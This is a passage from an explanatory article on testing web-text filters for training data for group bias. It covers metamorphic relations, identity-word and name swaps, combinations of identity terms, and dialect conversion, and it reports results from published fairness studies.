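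A directional relation specifies which way the output may move. Let $t$ add a slur aimed at a person. The addition should never turn a rejected page into an accepted one:

$$f(t(x)) \le f(x)$$

A real pipeline could break this rule, even though it may sound too obvious to test. For example, adding a one-word slur to a 49-word page brings it up to the Gopher rules' 50-word minimum. If the toxicity filter misses the slur, the pipeline accepts the page because of it. Quality classifiers could make a similar mistake, since most of those Lucy and colleagues examined gave longer pages higher scores.

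However, a filter that accepts everything also satisfies this relation, because 1 is not greater than 1. To catch it, the tester needs an edit that requires a rejection. For example, the tester could replace the text of an accepted page with a pornographic advertisement and require $f(t(x)) = 0$. This test can't catch a filter that rejects everything, because such a filter never accepts a page to edit. To catch that filter, the tester needs some plainly good pages that must be accepted.

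The table shows the results of these four tests for the two useless filters and for the invented blocklist from earlier, which contains "lesbian" but otherwise catches only pornography. The results assume that the slur is also on the blocklist.

| Test | Accepts everything | Rejects everything | Blocklist with "lesbian" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping "straight" for "lesbian" changes nothing | Passes | Passes | Fails |
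| Adding a slur never gains acceptance | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| An accepted page turned into pornography is rejected | Fails | Nothing to test | Passes |
| Plainly good pages without the word "lesbian" are accepted | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Ribeiro and colleagues built the same variety of tests into CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, like the plainly good pages above. They adapted the other two types, invariance tests and directional expectation tests, from metamorphic testing. A tester lists the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation or names, and tries to write tests of each type for each one.

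They tried it on commercial systems that rate the sentiment of a text, using tweets to airlines for most of the edits. These are the failure rates for six of the tests:

| Edit | Expected result | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace a neutral word | No change | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | No change | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Change a person's name | No change | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
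| Change a place name | No change | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a positive phrase | Not more negative | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | Not more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues chose tests with high failure rates for publication, so these figures don't describe the systems' overall reliability. Google's system failed on 15.1% of name changes, but it also failed on 16.2% of changes to neutral words such as "the", so much of its reaction to names may be a reaction to edits in general. A tester who read only the row for name changes could mistake that reaction for a bias about names, so tests of filters also need control edits, such as changes to neutral words.

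In the directional tests, adding a phrase such as "You are lame" made Google's score noticeably more positive in over a third of cases, a fault that invariance tests do not check for.

Minimum functionality tests can also reveal group bias directly. All three commercial systems correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. A version of the language model BERT, trained on film reviews, always rated such sentences negative when the identity term was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". A filter could be tested the same way with a set of plainly good pages about each group. People would have to judge which pages qualify, but they are unlikely to disagree about pages that are plainly good.

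There is some evidence that organising tests this way helps. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given CheckList's descriptions of abilities to test found 5.5, and those also given its templates found 6.2.

### Choosing relations that fit the filter

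A relation can be too weak to catch a fault or so strict that it raises false alarms. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identify this as a central difficulty in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies. Their categories of application include fairness, factual errors and computer code, but not training-data filters. The closest work they describe is by Chan and Keung, who tested classifiers of content quality on question-and-answer websites. One of their edits duplicated text and was not supposed to change the classification. That relation would be wrong for a Gopher-style filter, because one of the filter's rules rejects pages with many repeated lines.

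Language models can suggest relations, but people still have to check them. In one experiment that the survey describes, many of the relations ChatGPT proposed for nine programs were vague or incorrect. In another, on 37 programs, language models found some valid relations that human testers had missed.

The survey also describes a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. In that study, minor demographic changes caused as many as a third of the relations to fail, and the retrieval step itself could introduce bias. Retrievers and filters both select documents, but a retriever ranks them for a particular question, so the figure is not an estimate for data filters.

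When testers can't run every possible relation, the order of testing matters. Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models*, ranked relations by how much the edited text differed from the original in wording, meaning and tone. Testing the most different pairs first improved their measure of fault detection by 22% over a random order. But this ranking can favor pairs with several changes, which make group bias harder to isolate. In their worked example, "The teacher explained the concept clearly" becomes "The engineer explained the idea effectively". If a filter accepted only one of those sentences, the tester couldn't tell which of the three changes was responsible.

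A filter that uses a language model as a grader may give the same document different scores on different runs. Zheng and colleagues note that this can happen even when the developer turns off random sampling. They recommend running each pair several times and comparing the distributions of the results. If the filter draws documents at random, as in Li and colleagues' method, the tester should compare the scores or the probabilities of selection, because the draw can select one of two identical documents and leave out the other.

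### What a text edit leaves out

Invariance under an identity swap resembles a definition of fairness from research on decisions about people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Take a person in group $a$ with other observed features $x$. Let $D_g$ be the decision this person would receive if their group were $g$ and the background factors that their group doesn't influence stayed the same. The definition is

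$$\Pr(D_a = d \mid a, x) = \Pr(D_{a'} = d \mid a, x)$$

for every decision $d$ and every other group $a'$. The left side is the probability of the decision given the person's actual group. The right side is the probability for the same person if their group had been $a'$, with everything that group membership influences changing as well.

That last condition is the important difference from a word swap. Kusner and colleagues illustrate it with a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively or have more accidents. The insurer's formula uses only the car's colour, so changing the driver's race on the form wouldn't change the price. But if the driver had belonged to another race, they might have bought a blue car and paid less. The formula therefore treats the group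 unfairly even though it doesn't use race.

*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, uses the term "causal fairness" for the simpler test that changes only the group attribute. A word swap is one such test. If the tester changes the blog post so that its author appears to be straight, the post keeps its length, its web address and its story about boxes. But if the author had actually been straight, she might have written about something else or published the post on a different site.

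To apply the full definition, the tester would have to infer the background factors behind the post, change the author's sexual orientation, and then predict what she would have written. Kusner and colleagues could do this for a few variables, such as race and exam results, by assuming a model of how those variables affect one another, but nobody has a reliable model of how a person's group affects everything they write.

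Even if such a model existed, full counterfactual fairness might be too strict for a filter. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision meets their definition if it depends only on features that group membership does not influence. A web page's topic, vocabulary, length and website could all depend partly on who wrote it, and a filter that ignored all of these would have almost nothing left to base a decision on. Kusner and colleagues mention versions of the definition that permit some kinds of influence, but somebody has to decide which kinds are acceptable.

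Asking what would have happened if a person had belonged to another race or gender also raises a philosophical problem. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that such questions often have no clear answer. Someone must choose which facts stay fixed, and different choices can give contradictory results. In their example, an algorithm refuses a loan to Nora, who is Latina. Asking whether it would have accepted her if she had not been Latina requires imagining a non-Latina Nora with the same income and history. If race partly consists of how other people have treated her, it is unclear whether that imagined person makes sense.

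Garg and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by limiting their claim. They change identity words in a text, not a person's identity, so anyone can see what changed. Their test can support the conclusion that a filter reacts to the word "lesbian" on certain pages, but not that it would have accepted a particular author's work if she had been straight. The tester should still state what stayed fixed, because replacing only "lesbian" is a different test from also replacing "my wife".

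The narrower test can find faults that even a well-labelled audit would miss. Garg and colleagues describe a case in which two identity terms appear in completely different contexts. A classifier could be right about every naturally occurring text with either term, and so have equal error rates for both groups, but fail when a swap puts one term in the other's usual context. In use, the filter would seem fair until people began to use the terms in new ways.

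### Testing each rule and the whole pipeline

A pipeline with $k$ rules accepts a page only if every rule accepts it:

$$F(x) = f_1(x) \times f_2(x) \times \cdots \times f_k(x)$$

If any rule rejects both versions of a pair, the pipeline's final decision can't flip, even if other rules treat the versions differently. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, only about 20% of the starting pool reached the English filter. Suppose a tester made pairs from random pages in that pool and ran them through the whole pipeline, and the English filter alone would flip on 10% of them. If those flips were equally common among the pages that earlier rules kept and discarded, the English filter's flips would show up in only about 2% of pairs. Later rules could reduce that further.

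The hidden flips do no harm while the earlier rules stay the same, because those rules remove the affected pages anyway. But if the developers relaxed a length limit, more pages would reach the biased filter, and the flips would start to change which pages end up in the training set.

A test of the whole pipeline can also miss bias when two rules are biased in opposite directions. If a blocklist rejects only the "lesbian" version of a page and a quality classifier rejects only the "straight" version, the pipeline rejects both versions. The test shows no flip, although each rule's decision changed with the swap.

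For these reasons, the tester should run every rule on both versions, even after one rule has rejected the page, and record each decision. Research on other software also supports testing each component separately. Segura and colleagues describe a study of an image encoder in which relations for individual components usually found more faults than relations for the whole program, and a later study found the same. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar approach for systems that combine a language model with other components.

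But separate tests can make a pipeline look fairer than it is, because small gaps add up. Suppose each of five rules accepts 99% of one group's documents and 97% of another's. If the rules reject documents independently of one another, the pipeline accepts

$$0.99^5 \approx 95.1\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.97^5 \approx 85.9\%$$

of the two groups' documents. A gap of 2 points at each rule has become a gap of 9.2 points. A developer who considered anything below 3 points acceptable would have approved all five rules.

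Real rules are rarely independent. If all five rejected exactly the same documents within each group, the final gap would still be 2 points. If no document failed more than one rule, the pipeline would accept 95% of one group's documents and 85% of the other's, a gap of 10 points. The overlap could also differ between the groups, so the tester has to measure the final gap on the whole pipeline rather than calculate it from the separate pass rates.

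Some faults appear only when steps interact. Suppose one step deletes any line containing "lesbian", and the next rejects pages with fewer than 50 words. If a 55-word page has the word in a ten-word line, the first step deletes that line and the second rejects the remaining 45 words. If the tester changes "lesbian" to "straight", the page keeps all its words and passes. Testing either step alone on the two original versions would not reveal this difference, because the first step never rejects a page and the second would receive 55 words in both cases.

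## How are identity words and names swapped?

Software can easily replace one word with another, but it is much harder to produce two versions of a document that differ only in the group feature and deserve the same decision. Most published swap results come from models that score toxicity, sentiment or job performance, so their flip rates don't estimate the rate for any data filter. The toxicity results come closest, because some developers use toxicity classifiers as filters.

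### Swap tests for toxicity classifiers

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training data explained why. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training set, then about

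$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 58\%$$

of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with roughly 6% of those containing "heterosexual".

By their definition, a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. To measure this, they wrote sentence templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled the gaps with terms from a list of about 50. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term $t$ they calculated the false positive rate $FPR_t$, the share of harmless sentences that the model called toxic, and compared it with the overall rate:

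$$\sum_t |FPR - FPR_t|$$

Adding 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the terms most associated with toxic comments reduced this sum by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it.

Two terms can have equal error rates and still cause flips when a tester swaps them, so Garg and colleagues compared each text with its own swapped versions. If $\Phi(x)$ is the set of swapped versions of a text $x$, and $s$ is the model's score, the gap for that text is

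$$\frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |s(x) - s(x')|$$

In real forum comments of up to ten tokens, swapping among 35 common identity terms changed a standard toxicity model's score by an average of 0.140 for harmless comments and 0.241 for toxic ones. The same model gave "Some people are Christian" a 4% probability of being toxic, "Some people are Jewish" 28% and "Some people are Muslim" 46%. A filter that rejected anything above 50% would accept all three sentences, but one with a 40% limit would reject only the sentence about Muslims.

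### One document, step by step

Here is an invented notice from a tenants' newsletter:

> Denise wore a black coat to her first meeting as chair. She is a Black woman who grew up on Hill Street, and she promised to get the lifts repaired. An older man who once marched with the Black Power movement gave her a hug.

Suppose a tester wants one version with a different race and another with a different gender.

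The tester needs a list of identity terms and a replacement for each. For the notice, "Black" and "white" form one pair, and "woman" and "man" another. Real lists are much longer. *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) has 15,123 terms for race, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation. Klu and Sethi started from sources such as United Nations population tables and glossaries from LGBTQ organisations, and language experts then added plurals, common misspellings and combinations such as "trans folks". The list also records whether a term is neutral or pejorative, because replacing a neutral word with a slur changes more than the group.

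Meta AI built its list from words that people use to describe themselves, rather than from dictionaries. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022), Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues found replacement pairs using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts in which it appears. This saves work, but words that appear in similar contexts are not always equivalent, so someone should still check the pairs.

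To find the mentions to swap, the program should search for whole words, because a search for the letters "man" would also find "woman". In the notice, it finds "black" three times and "woman" and "man" once each. No list of terms catches every mention. Klu and Sethi acknowledge that theirs lacks phrases that imply a group without naming it, such as "same-sex marriage".

**Resolve ambiguous words.** The first "black" describes a coat. Klu and Sethi's software can work out which noun an adjective modifies and keep the match only if the noun refers to a person, so it would ignore "black coat" and keep "Black woman". It would probably also ignore "Black Power", where "Black" does refer to race, and it could miss "She is Black", where no noun follows.

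On comments that people had already labelled, these checks made the software miss more real mentions. Simple matching of whole words scored 91.1% on F1, a measure that falls with both missed mentions and false alarms, while the best method, a specially trained model, scored 91.9%. A tester could therefore use simple matching for most terms and read the matches for the few ambiguous ones. If the program misses a document's only mention, the tester only loses a seed document, but if it replaces one mention and misses another, the new version may contradict itself.

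Garg and colleagues swapped identity words in both directions, so "Black and white tenants" became "white and Black tenants". Replacing only "Black" with "white" would have produced "white and white tenants".

**The grammar may need repair after a swap.** Changing "Black" to "white" needs no repair here, but changing it to "Asian" would turn "a" into "an". The gender swap needs more changes. Denise gets a new name, "she" becomes "he", and "her" becomes "his" before "first meeting" but "him" after "gave". The older man stays a man because he is a different person from Denise.

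A reader should confirm that each version is grammatical and plausible, that nothing else has changed, and that both versions deserve the same decision. The tester also needs a control edit. Changing "lifts" to "pipes" is safer than changing the colour of the coat, because a filter that only counts words treats "black" the same way in "black coat" and "Black woman".

| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
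| Race swapped | Denise wore a black coat to her first meeting as chair. She is a **white** woman who grew up on Hill Street, and she promised to get the lifts repaired. An older man who once marched with the Black Power movement gave her a hug. |
| Gender swapped | **Dennis** wore a black coat to **his** first meeting as chair. **He** is a Black **man** who grew up on Hill Street, and **he** promised to get the lifts repaired. An older man who once marched with the Black Power movement gave **him** a hug. |
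| Control | Denise wore a black coat to her first meeting as chair. She is a Black woman who grew up on Hill Street, and she promised to get the **pipes** repaired. An older man who once marched with the Black Power movement gave her a hug. |

### Pairs that deserve different decisions

If the program had replaced every racial use of "Black", it would have changed "Black power movement" to "white power movement" in the description of the older man. "Black power" is a slogan of the struggle for Black civil rights, while white supremacists use "white power". The pair is asymmetric because a toxicity filter could reasonably score the two versions differently. Garg and colleagues give this example and a simpler one, "That's so gay", which is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight".

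The researchers expected asymmetric pairs to be more common among toxic comments, because an attack on a vulnerable group is often weaker when the target changes. They therefore reported toxic and harmless comments separately and concentrated on the harmless ones. Their error analysis partly supports this expectation. They used a method called logit pairing to train a model to score swapped versions almost identically, and it missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had flagged. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart. The new model also flagged 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, none of them asymmetric.

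Even in non-toxic documents, swapping an identity term can change the score a quality filter should give. Changing "the first Black president of the United States" to "the first white president" turns a true statement into a false one, so a filter that grades accuracy should score it lower. Changing "Christians go to church" to "Jews go to church" also makes the sentence less accurate.

Excluding asymmetric pairs can also hide real bias. Testers who see the results before deciding what to exclude can find a reason to excuse almost any flip. Excluding every document about racism or sexuality drops many of the pages that filters are most likely to misjudge, such as the discussions of same-sex marriage that the C4 blocklist removed.

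As a safeguard, people who know what the filter is for should judge the pairs before anyone runs it, marking those whose two versions it ought to treat differently. The tester can then report the flip rate with and without the marked pairs. Suppose 80 of 1,000 pairs flip, and the judges had marked 100 pairs, including 50 of the 80. The flip rate is 8% with the marked pairs and 3.3% (30 of 900) without them. Reporting both rates lets readers who disagree with the judges see how much the result depends on the judges' decisions.

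The excluded asymmetric pairs are still useful for a different test. If the judges rate a "white power" version as worse than its "black power" counterpart, the filter should never accept the "white power" version and reject the other.

### Templates, real documents and rewrites

Short templates give the tester the most control, because every term appears in the same sentences and the right decision is usually obvious. But the templates don't resemble web pages. A Gopher-style filter would reject all of Dixon and colleagues' example sentences for having fewer than 50 words, so its flip rate would be zero whatever terms the tester used. Templates are more useful for testing a toxicity classifier alone than a whole pipeline.

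Editing real documents avoids this problem. Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *BiasFinder*, automated the process for sentiment classifiers, which predict whether a text is positive or negative. For a gender test, their program works as follows:

1. It finds people's names in a text and groups together all the expressions that refer to the same person, such as "Drew Barrymore", "she" and "her".
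2. It keeps the text only if it finds one such group for a person, and every expression in the group is a name, a gendered pronoun or a phrase built on a gendered noun, such as "that guy from Blade Runner".
3. It replaces each expression with a blank that records its grammatical role, so that "her" in "her part" and "her" in "I saw her" get different blanks.
4. It fills all the blanks with male words to make one set of versions and with female words to make another.
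5. It runs the classifier and records every male–female pair with different predictions.

The second step prevents the program from mixing up two people's pronouns, but it also excludes many texts about couples and families.

Asyrofi and colleagues compared this with an older set of 140 fixed templates, such as "I made ___ feel angry". They counted the pairs that flipped for five classifiers trained on film reviews and five trained on tweets. For BERT trained on film reviews, the edited reviews produced 7,723 flips and the fixed templates produced 5,674. They treat the higher count as a success for their method, but the count depends on how many pairs the tester makes. For example, a template with 30 male and 30 female names produces 900 pairs.

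Their figures allow a rough estimate of the rates, assuming that half of each template's versions were male and half female. The fixed templates then gave 126,000 pairs, of which 4.5% flipped, and the edited reviews gave at least 1.9 million pairs, of which fewer than 0.4% flipped. The BERT version trained on tweets showed the opposite pattern, with flips in about 0.2% of the fixed-template pairs and roughly 2% of the pairs made from tweets. Neither kind of text consistently gives higher flip rates, so a filter test should use documents like those the filter will process.

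Edited documents can also read badly. Two native speakers rated samples of the edited text for fluency on a scale from 1 to 3. Gender swaps averaged 2.61, while occupation swaps averaged 1.77. In one occupation swap, "driver of the tour car" became "secretary of the tour car". A quality filter is supposed to penalise nonsense, so a change in its decision caused by a sentence like that would not be evidence of bias.

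A language model can handle more complicated changes. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP (2022)* describes a "perturber", a model that takes a passage, a word to change and a target group, and rewrites the passage to match that group. The model may also change the style, which can be enough to reverse a quality classifier's decision. The tester can control for this by having the model also rewrite the original with the group unchanged, then comparing the two rewrites.

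Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) combined several of these techniques in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. They tested 18 language models that grade customer-service staff by reading transcripts and answering questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" This task is similar to data filtering in which a language model applies written criteria. The researchers replaced names and pronouns, inserted phrases from prepared lists, and used another language model to check that the meaning had stayed the same. If an edited transcript failed the check, they tried up to three more times before discarding it.

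Across 3,000 real transcripts, between 5.4% and 13.0% of answers flipped, depending on the model. Those averages include changes unrelated to identity, such as adding the employee's past scores, so they don't measure identity swaps alone. Information about past performance had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4% of answers. More accurate models were not reliably more consistent, and telling the models to be fair helped only a little.

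### Names

A name can suggest a person's race, gender, age, religion and social class. Replacing "Margaret" with "Imran" could change all five, so a different filter decision would not show which one mattered. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues illustrate their gender test by changing "Michael" to "Priya", which also changes the person's apparent ethnicity.

People also don't always read a name as the tester intends. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis asked people which race they associated with different names. They were less likely to see a name as Black if it was common among children of highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen or Nia, than among children of less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn or Tanisha. A tester who chooses only the most recognisable names may therefore be testing both race and class.

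For their gender test, Asyrofi and colleagues chose the 30 most common American names for each gender, leaving out any that both genders use. Taking all the names from one country kept nationality from affecting the comparison. Their test for country of origin was weaker. It used only one male and one female name from each of 26 countries, so it can't distinguish a reaction to the country from a reaction to that particular name. Each name also had to be unique to its country, which excludes widely shared names such as Maria and favours unusual ones. One pair replaces "Waabberi", from Somalia, with "Keyghobad", from Iran.

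Rare names cause another problem. A common name is often a single token, while a rare one may take several. Some filters reject documents with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. For a document of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. Suppose a 100-token document has a perplexity of 20, and the name "Emily" is one token that contributes 5 to the sum of $-\log p_i$. A rare name takes three tokens and contributes 15. The document now has 102 tokens and a perplexity of about 20.8. If the filter's limit is 20.5, the document flips because the name is rare, whatever group it suggests.

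To reduce this effect, a tester can match names on several features:

- how often they appear in text like the filter's training data
- how many tokens the filter's own tokeniser splits them into
- how many letters they have
- when they were popular, so that they suggest people of similar ages

The tester should use many names for each group, so that one odd name can't determine the result. The tester should also swap names within a group, such as "Emily" for "Sarah". If those swaps flip the filter's decision as often as swaps between groups do, the filter is probably reacting to names in general.

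Matching names by frequency can hide a real disadvantage. If one group's names are rarer in the filter's training data, a filter that penalises rare names will reject more pages about that group, and a matched test leaves out this effect. A matched test can show whether the filter reacts to a name's association with a group, but a tester who also wants a better idea of how much text the group loses needs a second test, with names drawn in their natural proportions.

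A name alone may also be too weak a signal. In some tests, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues changed only the name, and in others they added cues such as a few words of Spanish or the expression "Inshallah". They conclude that such linguistic cues are a persistent source of bias. But added phrases make a transcript longer and can change its meaning. "Inshallah" means "God willing", and it might make a promise to call a customer back sound less certain. A fair comparison would add a similar expression, such as "God willing", to the other version.

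### Several identity words at once

A filter can pass every test of a single identity word and still treat combinations of those words differently. Suppose a page scores 0.60 and the filter accepts anything above 0.50. Adding "Black" lowers the score by 0.06, and so does adding "gay". The page passes with either word alone, but with both it scores 0.48 and fails. A particular combination can also change a classifier's score by more than the sum of the words' separate effects.

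Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, built a benchmark to test language models on combinations of identity attributes. They took existing fairness questions that mention one attribute and inserted others, so that "a man and a woman" became "an Asian man and an Asian woman". They tested ten models on the resulting 479,066 items. One of the four tasks, deciding whether a passage contains bias or stereotypes, resembles what a toxicity filter does.

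On that task, the effect depended heavily on which word was added to items about gender. With "white", Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers became wrong on 43.6% of the items it had previously got right, and became right on 14.8% of those it had got wrong. With "Black", those figures were 33.6% and 43.7%. Its F1 score fell by 0.118 with "white" and rose by 0.170 with "Black". A tester who looked only at the F1 gain with "Black" would not know that a third of the model's correct answers had become wrong.

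Inserting any word might disturb a model, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a control with five models. They inserted "white", "Black" or "standing" in the same position in a task that involved choosing the least biased of several options. Average F1 rose by 0.025 with "white" and 0.102 with "Black", but fell by 0.008 with "standing", so the insertion alone doesn't explain the average effect of "Black". That effect varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini's score rose by 0.201, while the scores of two Qwen models hardly changed.

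Faulty pairs can remain after an automatic check. In the benchmark's quality control, GPT-5.2 first rejected edits that were implausible or changed the meaning, such as "child female employee". Two experts then examined a random 10% of the remaining items, and 93.5% of those passed. If the rest are equally good, about 31,000 of the edited items are faulty. In a filter test where only 5% of pairs flip, a 6.5% error rate means that faulty pairs could account for every flip. People should therefore review the flipped pairs, mixed with pairs that did not flip so that the reviewers can't tell which are which.

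## How can dialect or style be changed while the meaning stays fixed?

Replacing a name leaves the rest of a page unchanged, but changing the dialect can affect the grammar, vocabulary and spelling of every sentence, and each change might accidentally alter the meaning. The tester also has to decide what counts as dialect, because swear words, missing full stops and "lol" appear in casual writing in every variety of English. If a rewrite removes them along with the dialect grammar, either removal could cause a change in the filter's result.

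### One sentence in African American English

In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, while "she working" means that she is working now. Linguists call the first form habitual "be", and Standard American English needs an extra word such as "usually" to express the same meaning. Speakers can leave out "is" where Standard American English allows the short form "'s", so "she tired" is grammatical but "I know where she" is not. Two negative words in a clause can express a single negation, as in "I ain't doing no dishes". Writers may also spell words the way they sound. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) gives the examples "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about".

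The table changes an invented sentence one feature at a time. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Feature added | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| None | My sister is usually working on Sundays, so she is tired, and she doesn't want anything to eat. |
| Habitual "be" | My sister **be** working on Sundays, so she is tired, and she doesn't want anything to eat. |
| "Is" left out | My sister be working on Sundays, so **she tired**, and she doesn't want anything to eat. |
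| Verb form | My sister be working on Sundays, so she tired, and she **don't** want anything to eat. |
| Multiple negation | My sister be working on Sundays, so she tired, and she don't want **nothing** to eat. |
| Spelling | My sister be **workin** on Sundays, so she tired, and she don't want **nothin** to eat. |

A careless converter might replace every "is" with "be". That would produce "so she be tired", which means she is tired regularly, and the two versions would no longer mean the same thing.

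Running a filter on all six versions shows where its decision changes, but the last feature added isn't necessarily the main cause. If every feature lowers the score by the same amount, the one that takes it below the threshold will seem to matter most. The tester should therefore record scores as well as decisions, and try each feature alone.

The conversion also shortens the sentence from 18 words to 16. At that rate, a 54-word page would shrink to 48 words and fail the Gopher rules' 50-word minimum. The tester shouldn't pad the shorter version to prevent this, because dropping those words is part of the dialect.

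*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides some evidence about which dialect features matter most. It reports a test of six language models on real tweets split into two halves. After a first half in African American English, the models assigned a higher probability to a Standard American English ending than to the original ending. This preference was strongest in tweets with clause-level features, especially multiple negation, and weaker in those with habitual "be" or auxiliaries such as "finna". The models were continuing text rather than filtering it, but a perplexity filter relies on the same kind of probability, so multiple negation is a sensible feature to test first.

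### Converting text by rule

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that converts Standard American English into any of 50 dialects using 189 grammatical rules. The rules are based on a database in which 87 linguists documented the features of English varieties around the world. The program identifies the grammatical role of each word, then finds the constructions that each rule changes. How often it applies a rule depends on how common the feature is in the target dialect. It always applies obligatory features, applies features that are neither pervasive nor rare 60% of the time, applies rare ones 30% of the time, and never applies features that the dialect lacks.

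The program can convert any number of real web pages without changing their topics or punctuation. The tester can also switch on one rule at a time to produce something like the table above.

Ziems and colleagues asked 72 dialect speakers to check 19,000 sentence pairs. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to assess, 74 were over 95% accurate and none fell below 81%. But a sentence can contain several changes, and one mistake makes the whole conversion wrong. On short questions, complete conversions were 82.7% accurate for Chicano English and 66.1% for Indian English, which has more dialect features per sentence.

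Whole web pages would fare worse. Suppose a page contains 40 changes, each of them is correct 99% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole page is correct is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 67\%$$

If converting a page takes 40 independent changes and each is 95% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 13%. A quality filter might then reject the converted page because of a sentence that no speaker of the dialect would write. Native speakers should therefore read at least the pairs where the filter's decision changes, mixed with some where it doesn't.

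Counting unchanged questions as pairs also makes the flip rate look too low. The program altered only 21.6% of the questions when converting them to Chicano English. If a tester counted them all, a filter that flipped on 10% of the altered questions would appear to have a flip rate of about 2%.

There is little evidence that the rules are accurate for African American English. Only one of the 72 speakers spoke the urban African American variety, while 29 spoke Chicano English. The rules also cover only grammar, so a filter could pass the test and still reject pages containing "talmbout" ("talking about").

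Asking a general language model to write in the dialect would also change vocabulary and spelling, but Harvey and colleagues advise against it because earlier studies found that language models exaggerate dialect features and imitate groups the way outsiders do. The researchers consider Multi-VALUE imperfect but safer, because its changes are based on linguists' records.

### What else changed in the paired tweets

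Another approach is to have people rewrite real dialect text. In 2020, Groenwold and colleagues published 2,019 tweets paired with Standard American English versions written by crowdworkers. They chose tweets that a dialect classifier rated at least 99.9% likely to be African American English. These pairs became a standard resource for testing language models.

Harvey and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't use the pairs to isolate the effect of dialect, because the rewrites also changed vocabulary and formality. The workers had instructions to expand abbreviations, correct punctuation and remove emoticons. They were also supposed to keep swear words, apart from one racial slur, but often removed them. In more than 10% of pairs, the original tweet had more of the common swear words than the rewrite, not counting the slur.

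One tweet in the collection begins "Have you ever noticed ppl say 'that's funny'". In the rewrite, "ppl" becomes "people" and "that's" becomes "that is". The whole tweet contains none of the dialect features described above, so the pair tests only formality. In another pair, the worker changed an obscene insult to men into a mild remark about their pain tolerance and added "What do you think?"

These differences are a serious problem for a test of data filters. A blocklist of common swear words could treat the two versions differently in roughly a tenth of the pairs, even if none of its entries were related to dialect. C4's makers also kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, so a rewrite could pass that rule just because the worker added a full stop. Nearly all tweets, like short templates, would fail a 50-word minimum in both versions.

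The slur is harder to classify. Harvey and colleagues treat its replacement as a change of vocabulary rather than formality. Pairs that flip because of this slur may show a real loss of dialect text, as with the C4 blocklist, so a tester should report them separately instead of deleting them.

A third version of each tweet would separate the effect of formality from that of grammar. It would have the rewrite's corrected punctuation and spelled-out abbreviations but keep the original's swear words and dialect grammar. If the filter's decision changed between the original and this middle version, the cause would be formality. The tester could attribute a change between the middle version and the rewrite to dialect only after restoring any swear words the worker had removed from the rewrite.

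Harvey and colleagues used a similar design to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They converted shoppers' questions into five dialects with Multi-VALUE, then made versions of every question without capitals, without punctuation and with typing errors. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects, and typing errors made the problem worse. Although Rufus is a chatbot, the result suggests that testing a data filter only on tidy text could underestimate its errors on casual writing in a dialect.

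In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate all 2,019 tweet pairs on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models rated the African American English versions more negatively on average, and the difference grew when both versions appeared in the same prompt. The politeness ratings are hard to interpret because many of the original tweets contain extra swear words. The increase in the difference is more informative because the same pairs were used in both settings. However, showing two tweets together might also make a difference in formality more noticeable.

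This could matter for quality classifiers, because some developers train them on a language model's choices between two documents. If comparison increases a model's bias, testing the model on one document at a time would underestimate the bias in those training labels.

### Natural dialect and a round trip

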